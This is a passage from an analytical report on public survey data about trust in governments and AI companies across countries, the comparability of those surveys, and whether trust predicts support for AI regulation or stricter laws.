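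The OECD survey gives this explanation some support, because it asked about governments both as regulators and as users of AI. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 42% thought their government would regulate new technology appropriately, but only 32% were confident that government agencies using AI would protect people's personal information. Slightly more expected agencies to treat people fairly (35%) or to be open about where they used AI (34%). More people expected better services (43%) and lower costs (42%). So governments lose some of their lead in trust when people are asked how they would handle AI and data themselves.

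Australia fits this pattern less closely. *Australian privacy concerns rise as trust in AI companies falls* (Digital Watch, 2026) reports that in a 2026 survey by the country's privacy regulator, only 4% of people said they trusted AI companies, while government agencies were among the most trusted organisations. This suggests that Australians' trust in their government extends beyond its role as a regulator.

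The next table shows the share of people who trusted their own country to regulate AI, from Pew, alongside the share who trusted that companies using AI would protect their data, from Ipsos's 2026 survey. The last column gives the trust gap within Ipsos's 2025 survey, where the same people answered both questions.

| Country | Trust own country to regulate AI (Pew 2025, %) | Trust companies that use AI with their data (Ipsos 2026, %) | Trust gap (points) | Trust gap within Ipsos 2025 (points) |
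|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 64 | 27 | +37 | +10 |
| Germany | 70 | 42 | +28 | +8 |
| Australia | 65 | 37 | +28 | +13 |
| France | 47 | 26 | +21 | +11 |
| South Korea | 55 | 36 | +19 | +7 |
| India | 89 | 74 | +15 | −1 |
| Japan | 41 | 30 | +11 | +1 |
| United States | 44 | 34 | +10 | −2 |
| Brazil | 36 | 43 | −7 | +1 |
| Italy | 37 | 61 | −24 | −4 |

The gap is smaller in every country when both answers come from the same people. Canada's falls from 37 points to 10, and Italy's nearly disappears. Much of the spread in the fourth column must therefore come from combining two surveys with different methods and wording, so Canada's 37 points is not a reliable measure of the gap there. The direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. Governments are clearly ahead on both versions of the comparison in Canada, Germany, Australia, France and South Korea. Italy is the only country in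 the table where companies lead on both versions and by more than a couple of points on at least one.

If distrust of companies makes people want laws, and trust in government makes them think laws will work, public support for binding rules should be strongest in the first five countries in the table and among the weakest in Italy.

However, the size of the gap is not enough for such a prediction, because countries with very different levels of trust can have the same gap. In the Ipsos survey, India's gap is −1 and the United States' is −2, but about two-thirds of Indians trust the government and a similar share trust the companies, compared with about a third of Americans for each. Indians therefore tend to have little reason to fear the companies and good reason to think a law would work, while Americans tend to have reason to want a law but doubt that the government would regulate properly.

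## How far the surveys can be compared across countries

In late March 2025, two polling organisations asked Americans almost the same question. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) shows that 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while Ipsos found that 31% trusted the US government to regulate it responsibly. Pew interviewed people from 24 to 30 March and Ipsos from 21 March to 4 April, so a change in opinion is unlikely to explain the difference.

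Sampling error explains only a little of the difference. Poushter and colleagues give a margin of error of 1.9 points for the American survey, and Ipsos gives 3.5 points for a sample of 1,000. Together these could account for a gap of about four points, but the actual gap is 13. Undecided respondents don't explain it either, since 58% of people in the Ipsos survey said they did not trust the government, compared with 47% in Pew's.

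Across the 21 countries in both surveys, the two figures differ by 14 points on average. Their correlation is only 0.32, where 1 would mean that the surveys agreed perfectly about which countries are more trusting. Without India and Indonesia, which score high in both surveys, the correlation is about zero.

### Recruiting respondents

Pew drew random samples of the population. In the United States, it recruits a standing panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses, and it phones panel members who don't answer online. Ipsos, Edelman, and the study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG rely mostly or entirely on online panels, usually made up of people who signed up to take surveys.

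| Country | How Pew reached people | Trust own country to regulate AI (Pew, %) | Trust government to regulate AI (Ipsos, %) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Face to face | 89 | 65 | +24 |
| Netherlands | Phone | 68 | 48 | +20 |
| Australia | Random panel, mainly online | 65 | 46 | +19 |
| United Kingdom | Phone | 57 | 39 | +18 |
| United States | Random panel, mainly online | 44 | 31 | +13 |
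| Turkey | Face to face | 60 | 48 | +12 |
| Spain | Phone | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Indonesia | Face to face | 74 | 76 | −2 |
| Italy | Phone | 37 | 50 | −13 |
| Mexico | Face to face | 50 | 67 | −17 |
| Argentina | Face to face | 33 | 61 | −28 |

The gap is 13 points in the United States, where 96% of Pew's respondents answered online, and 19 points in Australia, where Pew also used an online panel. People may give more polite answers to an interviewer than they do online, which would raise Pew's figures, but this probably doesn't explain the gap in these two countries.

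Online samples may also include too many educated people. Poushter and colleagues found that 67% of people in Britain with postsecondary education trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 49% of those with less education. If the more educated group made up half of a sample but only a quarter of the population, the survey would overstate trust by four to five points. That error would matter, but it is far smaller than 14 points, and Ipsos weights its samples to match census data.

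Ipsos warns that its samples in some countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Among these countries, its figures are higher than Pew's in Brazil, Mexico and Indonesia but lower in South Africa and Turkey, so no single correction would remove the differences. Ipsos considers its Argentine sample representative of adults under 75, yet the gap between the two surveys is largest in Argentina.

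Online samples are a bigger problem in countries where many people have never heard of AI. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents to the Melbourne and KPMG survey were disproportionately urban and educated. More than 90% of them had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies. But 32% of the Nigerians whom Pew interviewed face to face had heard nothing about AI, and another 6% gave no answer. If the online sample represents only the remaining 62%, the share of all Nigerians with such confidence could be as low as 56%.

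Random recruitment also has a weakness because most people decline. In the American survey, 89% of the panel members Pew approached took part, but the response rate is 3% when it includes everyone who refused to join the panel or later left it. Pew's 44% is probably the better estimate for its own question, but it isn't a perfect standard for judging the others.

### Small differences in wording

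Pew asked about trust in "the United States", while Ipsos asked about "the government". In March 2025, an American who disliked the Trump administration but had some faith in the courts, the states and the federal agencies could have answered yes to Pew and no to Ipsos.

The answer options differed too. Pew offered "some trust", which suits a lukewarm respondent, and 37 of its 44 percentage points came from people who chose it. Ipsos asked people to agree or disagree with a statement that they trusted the government. If about a third of the Americans who chose "some trust" would not have agreed with the Ipsos statement, that alone would produce the 13-point gap.

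This can't explain the gap in India, where 71% told Pew they had "a lot" of trust, already more than Ipsos's total of 65%. The samples can't fully explain it either. Ipsos interviewed about 2,200 Indians, 1,800 of them face to face, but only in towns and cities and mostly from better-off groups. A little over a third of Indians live in urban areas. If 65% of them and every rural Indian trusted the government, the national figure would be about 87%, still below Pew's 89%. Some mixture of sample, wording and setting must be responsible, but we can't separate their effects using the published figures.

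Translation adds uncertainty. Gillespie and colleagues had one translator put their questions into each language and another translate them back into English to catch errors. That helps, but a language may not distinguish "trust" from "confidence" exactly as English does.

### Regulating AI versus developing it

The choice of task has a larger effect than these details. When Gillespie and colleagues asked about developing and using AI, people trusted companies more than governments, by 6 points in advanced economies and 19 in emerging ones. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, with its 30 countries sorted into the same two groups, governments led by 8 and 4 points. The trust gap therefore differs between the surveys by 14 points in advanced economies and 23 in emerging ones. The surveys cover different countries and use different scales, so wording may not account for all of this difference, but no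 other source of error examined here changes the trust gap as much.

Ipsos also compared trust in governments to do one task with trust in companies to do another. Its report says that more people trust governments than "companies developing AI", but the survey statement on companies was about whether companies that *use* AI would protect personal data. A fair comparison would require asking the same people who they trust to set and enforce safety rules for AI, with both governments and companies as options.

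### Where trust begins

Most published figures combine several answers into one percentage. Gillespie and colleagues report the full breakdown, so we can recalculate the share of people who express trust without counting "moderate confidence".

| Confidence to develop and use AI | Low (%) | Moderate (%) | High (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big technology companies, emerging economies | 16 | 29 | 55 |
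| Government, emerging economies | 35 | 26 | 39 |
| Big technology companies, advanced economies | 36 | 34 | 30 |
| Government, advanced economies | 42 | 32 | 26 |

Counting only high confidence, rather than moderate or high, lowers companies' score from 84% to 55% in emerging economies and from 64% to 30% in advanced ones. Companies still score higher than governments, by 16 points in emerging economies and four in advanced ones, and emerging economies still score higher than advanced ones. But the levels depend heavily on the cut-off. In advanced economies, almost two-thirds of people have at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, yet more have low confidence than high.

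The order of countries in Pew's survey can depend on which answers count as trust. Britain ranks above Argentina when "some trust" counts (57% versus 33%), but just below it when only "a lot of trust" does (12% versus 13%). Mexico also overtakes Australia under the stricter measure.

Differences in how many people are unsure also make countries harder to compare. In the US, 44% of respondents trust their own country to regulate AI and 9% aren't sure, while in Japan 41% trust theirs and 21% aren't sure. Among people who gave a definite answer, trust is higher in Japan, at 51% to 48%. Morning Consult's survey of trust in AI brands also offers a "don't know" option. Its net scores subtract distrust from trust, so they tend to be closer to zero in countries where many people have no opinion of a brand.

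### Habits of answering

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them, which researchers call acquiescence. Others avoid the ends of a scale, or favour them. Harzing (2006), in *Response Styles in Cross-national Survey Research*, compared 26 countries and found large differences in both habits. She also found that people used the ends of the scale more when they answered in their own language than in English.

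Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, matters most for Ipsos, which asks people to agree or disagree. A rough test compares how many people agree that AI makes them excited with how many agree that it makes them nervous.

| Country | AI makes me excited (%) | AI makes me nervous (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 79 | 58 | 137 |
| Malaysia | 77 | 55 | 132 |
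| India | 65 | 65 | 130 |
| United States | 38 | 64 | 102 |
| Germany | 45 | 46 | 91 |
| Belgium | 32 | 50 | 82 |
| Japan | 46 | 29 | 75 |

A person can be both excited and nervous, so a high sum doesn't prove that people are agreeing out of habit. But mixed feelings seem to be common in Japan, which has the lowest sum. When Pew asked people to choose, 55% of Japanese respondents said they were equally concerned and excited, one of the highest shares in its survey. Japanese respondents may just be less inclined to agree with a statement.

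If a habit of agreeing with statements explained the whole difference between Thailand and Japan, it would add about 31 points per statement, which is most of the 39-point difference between them in trust that companies using AI will protect personal data. That assumption is extreme, and another question in the same survey counts against it. When Ipsos asked whether products should have to disclose that they use AI, 83% of Thais and 66% of Japanese agreed, a difference of only 17 points. Indians, at least, do not agree with everything, since just 67% of them agreed with this statement, compared with 85% of Australians.

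Pew's data show that respondents in some countries tend to avoid the ends of the scale. When asked how much they trusted the United States to regulate AI, 39% of Argentines chose either "a lot of trust" or "no trust at all", but only 9% of Japanese did. This is one reason to be wary of counting only the strongest answers. But Japanese respondents do use the ends when they feel strongly, since 39% had no trust at all in China.

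The gap between trust in governments and trust in companies within a single survey is safer to compare across countries than either percentage alone, because subtracting one from the other removes some of these distortions. If Thais agree too readily, for example, they should do so about both governments and companies, and the gap will be roughly right.

### Candour in China

People in China may also give favourable answers because they fear the consequences of criticism. Researchers have tested this with list experiments, which hide each person's answer. They split respondents at random into two groups and show one group a short list of harmless statements. The other group sees the same list with one sensitive statement added, such as "I support the government". Respondents say only *how many* of the statements are true of them, not which ones. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second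 2.6, about 60% of people must agree with the sensitive statement.

Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, ran four list experiments in an online survey in China, using standard questions about support for the regime. Support was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points lower than when they asked directly. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that more than 90% of respondents expressed support for the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments. Carter and colleagues consider the lower figures an upper limit, because some respondents may not have trusted the method to protect them.

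List experiments need large samples to give precise results, and people who find the task confusing may miscount. But two separate teams found large differences in the same direction, so direct questions about the Chinese state very likely overstate support for it.

These results are most relevant to trust in the Chinese government to regulate AI. They are much less informative about companies, because neither study included questions about them. Criticising a retailer's use of data is presumably safer than criticising the Party, though people may be more careful about a company they see as close to the state.

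In Ipsos's 2026 survey, 73% of Chinese respondents trusted companies that use AI to keep their data safe. If they hid their distrust of companies just as much, a 25-point correction would lower that figure to 48%, still well above France (26%), Canada (27%) and the United States (34%), but no longer near the top. A 40-point correction, about the largest difference that Carter and colleagues found, would lower it to 33%, about level with the United States. So China is probably more trusting than France or Canada, but its place at the top of the rankings is much less certain.

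China is also missing from Pew's 2025 survey and from Ipsos's published report for that year. Stanford HAI obtained Ipsos's Chinese figures separately.

### Sponsors and pollsters

Most of the organisations behind these surveys sell related services. Edelman advises companies on communications, including how to win trust. KPMG sells services that help firms adopt AI. Ipsos does research for businesses and governments, and Ipsos' *The British reserve* describes a new centre for AI policy that works with government departments, regulators and companies. Pew is a non-profit that takes no policy positions.

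It is hard to say how these interests would bias the results. A firm that advises on trust can use bad news as easily as good news to sell its services. The Melbourne researchers published the figures showing low confidence as well as those showing high confidence.

A sponsor can influence which questions a survey asks. Ipsos (2026) surveyed people in 21 countries for Google and reported that they preferred advancing AI to protecting the industries it affects. According to Stanford HAI, 58% chose fostering advances in science, medicine and other fields, while 41% chose protecting industries through regulation. This question presents regulation as a way to protect industries and makes people choose between it and scientific and medical progress. When Gillespie and colleagues asked whether AI regulation was needed, without that trade-off, 70% said yes. Both results may be accurate, but the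 58% figure is poor evidence that people oppose safety rules.

Sponsors' interests may also affect how a report describes its findings. The Melbourne study calls low trust in AI "a significant challenge" and suggests "pathways" to wider adoption. Readers who think the distrust is justified could take the same numbers as good news.

### Comparisons that hold up

Repeating the same question gives much steadier results than switching to another survey. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people who told Ipsos they trusted their data to companies that use AI changed by three or four points on average across eleven countries, including India and France, and by eight points at most. By contrast, two surveys taken in the same few months of 2025 differed by an average of 14 points on trust in governments.

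Trust in companies that use AI has stayed surprisingly high in Italy, at 59% in 2023, 58% in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 61% in 2026. South Korea's figure stayed between 36% and 40%. Italy's results are consistent enough that something about the country, rather than chance, must produce them.

Large differences between countries within one survey are therefore fairly reliable. In Ipsos's 2026 results, India and Thailand are about 40 points or more above France, Japan and Canada, a gap larger than any error estimated here. The eight-point difference between Germany (42%) and the United States (34%) is much less reliable. The finding that people in emerging economies have more confidence in big technology companies also holds under a stricter cut-off, though it describes people who are online better than whole populations.

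Comparisons of regulatory trust are weaker because, outside the few countries that score high or low in both the Pew and Ipsos surveys, a country's rank can depend on which survey is used. Anyone testing whether regulatory trust predicts AI law should run the test with each survey separately and put little weight on a result that appears with only one.

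## Whether trust changes what individuals want from regulation

Comparing people within one country avoids many of the problems of comparing countries, because everyone answers the same questions in the same language about the same government. The results are mixed on whether trust affects what people want from regulation. In a seven-country survey from December 2025, people who trusted technology companies were at least as likely as others to say that AI requires regulation. In a 2023 American survey, people who trusted AI companies were clearly less willing to slow AI down. In both surveys, fear of AI was more strongly linked to support for regulation than trust in companies or government was.

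### Choosing between two sets of rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report the seven-country survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. It covered 14,239 adults online, about 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The main part was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals with randomly varied features.

Each respondent worked through three blocks of questions, on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, in random order. A block began with a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that area. The respondent then saw three pairs of proposals for regulating it, which makes nine pairs in all. One pair looked like this:

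| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| The actors developing it would be | government authorities | technology firms |
| It would regulate AI at the | national level | international level |

Respondents picked the proposal they preferred and then rated each one from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

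Someone who picks Proposal 1 may like its aim, its authors or its national scope, and a single choice can't show which. But the features varied at random across 256,302 proposals, so the proposals that aimed at safety had about the same mix of authors and scopes as those that aimed at innovation. If people chose the safety proposals more often, the aim must be the reason.

They did choose them more often, by 12 percentage points. By comparison, people chose rules written by governments only three points more often than rules written by companies, and international rules three points more often than national ones.

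These figures understate people's preferences when the proposals conflicted, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, the safety proposal must have won about 61% of the time. When the proposals differed on who would write the rules, the one that chose government won only about 52% of the time.

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1 to 7) | Preference for safety over innovation (points) | Preference for government over companies (points) |
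|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | +1.3 | +10.5 |
| Germany | 5.30 | +21.0 | +5.7 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | +22.2 | +5.2 |
| United States | 5.40 | +16.8 | +2.8 |
| India | 4.77 | +3.0 | +1.6 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | +9.3 | −2.6 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | +14.2 | −3.0 |

People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government authority to company authority, while Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. Indians and South Africans showed no clear preference. South Africa's figure is about as large as Brazil's but much less certain, because the survey had few South Africans with little schooling and counted some of them up to 16 times to make up for it. The preference for safety in China and India is small enough that it could be due to chance.

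Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to company rules where the state is less able to govern a complex technology. Pew's figures on people's trust in their own country to regulate AI fit this in four of the countries. Among these, trust is highest in Germany, followed by the UK, the US and Brazil. India doesn't fit, since it had the highest trust in Pew's survey but its people barely prefer government rules. In China, some people may have been wary of choosing against the state.

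The preference for government is also less stable than the preference for safety. It was three to four points stronger in the second and third blocks people saw than in the first, which implies that it was below one point in the first. The preference for safety didn't clearly change with the order. The preference for government also varied by topic, as people had almost no preference between government and companies on workplace AI but favoured government by nearly five points on policing.

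People rated every option above the neutral midpoint of 4 on average, so they didn't reject rules written by companies. The survey described the company option as "private self-regulation by technology firms" but didn't say whether firms would have to obey the rules, so this is weak evidence about how people view promises that companies are free to break.

### Trust and the demand for rules

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people how much confidence they had in their government and in technology companies. They compared people in the same country who were similar in age, education, income, occupation, political views and knowledge of AI.

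On the seven-point question about whether AI requires regulation, people with high trust in technology companies scored 0.13 points higher than people with low trust. People with high trust in government scored 0.12 points higher than those with low trust. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it as an opportunity, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

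This is evidence against the prediction that distrust of AI companies raises demand for law. A second version of the analysis, which looked only at whether a person agreed at all that AI requires regulation, is stronger evidence against it. People with high trust in technology companies had about 30% higher odds of agreeing than people with low trust.

Being over 65, having a degree and having a high income were each associated with about as large an increase in support for regulation as seeing AI as a risk. People who saw AI as neither an opportunity nor a risk supported regulation less than people who saw it as an opportunity, perhaps because they had thought less about AI.

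Trust seems to matter more for who people want to write the rules than for whether they want rules. People with high trust in government had a stronger preference for government rules, and people with high trust in technology companies had a weaker one, though even they slightly preferred government. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't plan these comparisons in advance, so the results need to be replicated, but they are plausible because people who agree that AI needs rules can still prefer whichever rule-maker they trust more.

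Trust levels by country partly fit this. In most of the seven countries, people had more confidence in technology companies than in government. The difference was especially large in India and South Africa, two of the three countries where people didn't prefer government rules.

### A different result from the United States

Bullock and colleagues asked Americans about tougher measures. Their question on slowing AI development combined three statements about public campaigns and government regulation. Their question on bans combined a ban on AI smarter than humans, a global ban on data centres large enough to train such AI, and a global ban on developing sentience in robots or AI.

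The table gives the results with and without perceived risk in the analysis. Each number is the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in trust or perceived risk. The comparison is between people who are alike on the other measures and on characteristics such as age, income and political orientation.

| | Slowing AI | Banning some AI | Slowing AI, with risk included | Banning some AI, with risk included |
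|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | +0.05 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | | +0.49 | +0.59 |

Support for both kinds of restriction was higher among people who trusted government more and lower among people who trusted AI companies more, which matches the first two predictions. But among people who saw AI as equally risky, the link between company trust and support for slowing AI was about half as strong, and the link with support for bans was small enough to be due to chance. Much of the effect of company trust may therefore come from making people less afraid of AI, though fear of AI could also make people distrust the companies.

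Americans who reported more trust in government on the one question directly about it were less likely to support slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28) or bans (−0.20). The relationship becomes positive only after accounting for other kinds of trust.

This happens because the kinds of trust overlap, and people who trust AI companies and AI products tend to oppose restrictions. The published correlations imply that the link with support for slowing AI is about zero among people with equal trust in AI companies, and about +0.1 among those who also have equal trust in AI products. The second figure is close to the +0.09 that Bullock and colleagues report for the single question.

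The positive result therefore applies to people who trust government more than one would expect from their trust in companies and AI. This gives some support to the second prediction, which was about such people. But in 2023, Americans with high trust in government were not the most supportive of restricting AI.

### Why the two studies disagree

Differences in control variables can explain part of the difference between the two surveys' results on trust in government, but not the difference in their results on trust in companies, which exists before any adjustment. In the American survey, trust in AI companies had an unadjusted correlation of −0.41 with support for slowing AI. In the seven-country survey, trust in technology companies had an unadjusted correlation of +0.04 with agreement that AI requires regulation.

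The link between trust and support could differ by country. Lundgren and Tallberg report it for all seven countries together, and only one in seven of their respondents was American, so the average could hide a negative link in the United States. Repeating the analysis with only their 2,012 American respondents would test this.

The year could also matter, especially for trust in government. For Americans, trusting the government meant trusting the Biden administration in mid-2023 and the Trump administration in December 2025. Lundgren and Tallberg describe the Trump administration's approach as favouring innovation and relying heavily on self-regulation by companies. Trusting a government that doesn't want strict rules gives people no reason to want them. The change of administration doesn't explain why trust in companies would also stop mattering.

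The most likely explanation is that the surveys asked about different things. Agreeing that "AI requires regulation" is easy, and someone who trusts OpenAI can do so while opposing a ban on the systems OpenAI is trying to build. Even perceived risk, which predicts support in both studies, has a correlation of only 0.11 with agreement that AI requires regulation, compared with 0.60 for support for slowing AI and 0.64 for support for bans.

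The questions about trust also differed. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about technology companies in general. Bullock and colleagues asked whether people trusted AI developers to put safety over profits and to control all current and future versions of their systems. Someone who answers no to those questions is close to saying that AI is dangerous.

People may also interpret "requires regulation" differently. Lundgren and Tallberg found that richer people were more supportive of AI regulation, but in the Melbourne and KPMG study by Gillespie and colleagues, 54% of people with high incomes thought it was necessary, compared with 72% to 75% of people in other income groups. In the same study, 69% of high earners thought existing rules were sufficient, compared with 28% of people with low incomes. Some high earners may have said that regulation wasn't necessary because they thought it was already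 in place.

Together, the two studies suggest that people who trust AI companies are less likely to support severe restrictions on AI but about as likely as others to support having some rules. Asking the same people about both would test this.

### Belief in the rules and trust in AI

Gillespie and colleagues treated trust in AI systems as the outcome and asked what predicts it. They used a structural equation model, which combines related survey questions into broader factors and estimates several relationships between those factors at once.

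| Factor | Link with trust in AI systems |
|---|---|
| Belief in adequate safeguards and confidence in institutions | +0.62 |
| Expected benefits of AI | +0.23 |
| Knowledge of AI and training in it | +0.11 |
| Concern about risks | −0.08 |

The model accounts for 79% of the variation in trust. The figure of 0.62 is weaker support than it looks for the prediction that law raises trust, because the factor behind it combines the belief that current laws and rules are enough to make AI safe with confidence in companies, governments, universities and healthcare organisations to use AI well. Someone who trusts Google and their local hospital could score fairly high without having much faith in the law.

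The second belief is also very similar to trust in AI itself, since people who expect nearly all users of AI to use it well would probably trust it. So we can't use the 0.62 to estimate how much trust a better law would create.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Gillespie and colleagues treat belief in the rules as a cause of trust in AI, while Bullock and colleagues treat trust in AI as a cause of views about the rules. Both rely on surveys in which each person answered once, and such data can fit either account. People may trust AI more because they believe the law protects them, or they may think the law is adequate because they already trust AI and see nothing going wrong.

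Some other factor could also cause both trust in AI and views on regulation. People with high incomes trust AI more and are more likely to think the rules are sufficient, perhaps because institutions have generally served them well. Researchers can adjust for income, but not for causes they didn't measure, and no adjustment shows which of the two attitudes came first.

Repeated surveys provide a little evidence about cause. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 17 countries in both 2022 and 2024. The average view of whether current laws were adequate didn't change, but employees' trust in AI at work fell in ten of the countries, so changing beliefs about the law probably didn't cause the fall. The researchers think trust fell because employees had learned more about AI's errors.

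In Germany, the share of people who thought AI laws were adequate fell from 41% to 31% between two surveys, even though the European Parliament approved the AI Act in that time. Passing the law wasn't enough to reassure people, but its rules didn't yet apply, so the surveys can't show whether enforcing them would.

### Experiments on safeguards and disclosure

Researchers could test whether law raises trust by telling a random half of their respondents about an AI law and how a regulator enforces it, then asking everyone how much they trust AI companies. Any difference between the halves would be an effect of the information.

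The closest experiments give little reason to expect a large effect. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2023 experiment in Belgium by Kleizen and colleagues in which telling people about measures to make AI ethical barely changed their trust. Those measures weren't laws, though, and a regulator that can fine companies might be more convincing.

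Some legal requirements could lower trust. The AI Act, for example, requires certain disclosures about AI use. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann (2025) in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less. Studies of news found similar penalties, while studies of advertising found effects in both directions. The experiments measured how disclosure changed trust in the person disclosing, not the effect of a law requiring it. Such a law might still raise trust in the system as a whole by making AI use harder to hide.

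Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that 72% of people in a 2024 British survey said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up ten percentage points from the previous survey. But respondents were predicting their own reactions, and people in the Belgian experiment reacted little when they heard about actual safeguards.

Theoretical work suggests that the effect of law depends on what people know about it and what it covers. *Trust AI regulation?* (2025) uses a game-theoretic model in which users can base their trust on how effective regulators are. Effective regulation, trustworthy AI and user trust then develop together, as long as regulation isn't too expensive. The model's weakness is its assumption that users can tell a good regulator from a bad one, which most people have little chance to do.

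*Regulating for trust* examines 16 factors that affect trust in AI and other automation. It concludes that law is more likely to influence trust by limiting the kinds of task AI may perform than by trying to make people aware that they tend to rely on machines too much. A ban on using AI for some task is also easier to notice than most rules, so it might partly avoid the problem that users can't judge regulators.

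### From people to countries

Even a solid link between trust and opinion among individuals may not hold between countries. In the OECD's 2025 survey, people who trust public institutions tend to be more optimistic about their government's use of AI, but countries where more people trust public institutions aren't consistently more optimistic.

The OECD asked people whether government agencies using AI would achieve six good outcomes, such as better services and fair treatment. People who expected their government to regulate new technologies appropriately were confident in 0.75 more of these outcomes, on average, than otherwise similar people. This was the largest difference associated with any view of government in the analysis, and about twice the difference between people under 30 and people over 50. But the analysis adjusts for country, so it compares Norwegians with other Norwegians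 and can't explain why Norway differs from Switzerland.

A made-up example shows how the two levels can come apart. Suppose that people who distrust AI companies are 20 points more likely to support a strict law in each of two countries:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who trust AI companies | 75% | 25% |
| Support for a strict law among people who trust them | 60% | 40% |
| Support for a strict law among people who distrust them | 80% | 60% |
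| Support for a strict law overall | 65% | 55% |

Country A, the more trusting country, has more support for the law, even though people who distrust companies are more likely to support it within each country. Something else, such as a tradition of strong regulation or good experiences with regulators, makes everyone in Country A more supportive. A researcher who saw only the national figures would conclude that trusting companies makes people want strict laws.

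In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who see AI as a risk support regulation more than people in the same country who see it as an opportunity. Yet of the seven countries, people in China are the most optimistic about AI and, on average, the most supportive of regulation.

Whether people expect good regulation may be a better guide to how countries differ in their attitudes to government AI than general trust in institutions. In the OECD survey, Switzerland and South Korea are unusually optimistic about government AI, and most people in both expect their government to regulate new technology appropriately (60% and 54%). Latvia, Slovakia, Ireland and Estonia are among the most sceptical about government AI, and only 26% to 33% of people there expect appropriate regulation. These countries are at the two ends of the range, so the pattern may be weaker among the rest. It is still a reason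 to compare countries on trust in regulation rather than general trust in government.

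## Whether countries with less trust have stricter AI law

Countries where people distrust both each other and companies tend to regulate ordinary business more heavily. So far, AI law doesn't follow this pattern. In Ipsos's 2026 survey, trust in companies that use AI averages about 43% across eleven countries with a general AI law and 45% across eight countries without one. It averages only 35% across five rich English-speaking countries that have no such law at the national level. However, this is a weak test because very few governments have decided on a general AI law independently of each other.

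### Distrust and the regulation of business

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known study of trust and regulation. It compares distrust in each country with the number of legal steps needed to open a business there in 1999. Distrust is measured as the share of World Values Survey respondents who said "you need to be very careful in dealing with people" rather than that most people can be trusted.

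Across 57 countries, distrust accounts for about a third of the variation in this measure (a correlation of 0.57). Nordic and English-speaking countries are trusting and require few steps, while Mediterranean, Latin American and African countries tend to be distrustful and require many. For rules on hiring, working hours and firing, distrust accounts for only about a ninth of the variation.

Even among countries with similar income, education and population, those where distrust is 20 points higher require about a third more steps to open a business. The result is similar for distrust of companies. Countries where the share of people with no confidence at all in major companies is ten percentage points higher require about 16% more steps.

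In a 2008 draft, Aghion and colleagues also found that distrustful countries controlled prices more and regulated minimum wages more heavily. The minimum-wage correlation was the strongest of all, but it covered only 21 mostly rich countries.

Finland, Norway and Sweden are exceptions to the pattern, with trusting populations but fairly rigid employment rules. The correlation also does not hold among poor countries, partly because several former communist countries combined high distrust with light regulation. This second exception matters for AI because some of the largest differences in trust in AI companies are between rich and poorer countries.

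### How distrust and regulation can sustain each other

Aghion and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain the correlation. People first become honest or dishonest, mainly through their upbringing, and can then start a business. On average, a business produces goods worth 0.5. An honest owner harms nobody, but a dishonest one imposes a cost *e*, greater than 1, on everyone else through pollution, shoddy goods or cheating.

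The public then votes on whether to require a permit to open a business. Officials can't tell which applicants are honest, so honest officials refuse everyone. Dishonest officials sell permits for a bribe, which honest applicants won't pay. So if permits are required, the only people who open businesses are dishonest applicants who meet a dishonest official and are productive enough to afford the bribe.

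Let *α* be the share of people who are honest. If we ignore a tiny bonus that the model gives to honest owners, average output minus harm is:

- without regulation: 1/2 − (1 − *α*)*e*
- with regulation: 1/2 × (1 − *α*)² × (3/4 − *e*)

The second line contains a square because both the owner and the official must be dishonest. The table gives the results for a harm of 1.5.

| Share of people who are honest | Output minus harm without regulation | Output minus harm with regulation |
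|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.35 | 0.00 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| 10% | −0.85 | −0.30 |

When 90% of people are honest, a ban on new businesses would waste a lot of useful work. When only half are honest, even corrupt regulation is better than none because it keeps out most harmful businesses. With these numbers, voters choose regulation if fewer than about 63% of people are honest.

Regulation then affects whether parents raise their children to be honest. Dishonest people do better in a regulated country, because they can buy permits and collect bribes, while honest people do slightly better in an unregulated one. A country therefore drifts towards one of two extremes, trust with few rules or distrust with many.

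In the model, people who think their government is corrupt might still ask it for more rules because they expect unregulated business to be worse. An American who has little faith in federal agencies could support an AI law for the same reason. This conflicts with the prediction that people need to trust the government before they support AI law.

The model assumes that business owners and officials come from the same population, which makes it harder to apply to AI. Most countries import their leading AI systems, so Canadians could trust each other a great deal but have very little trust in a company from California or Hangzhou.

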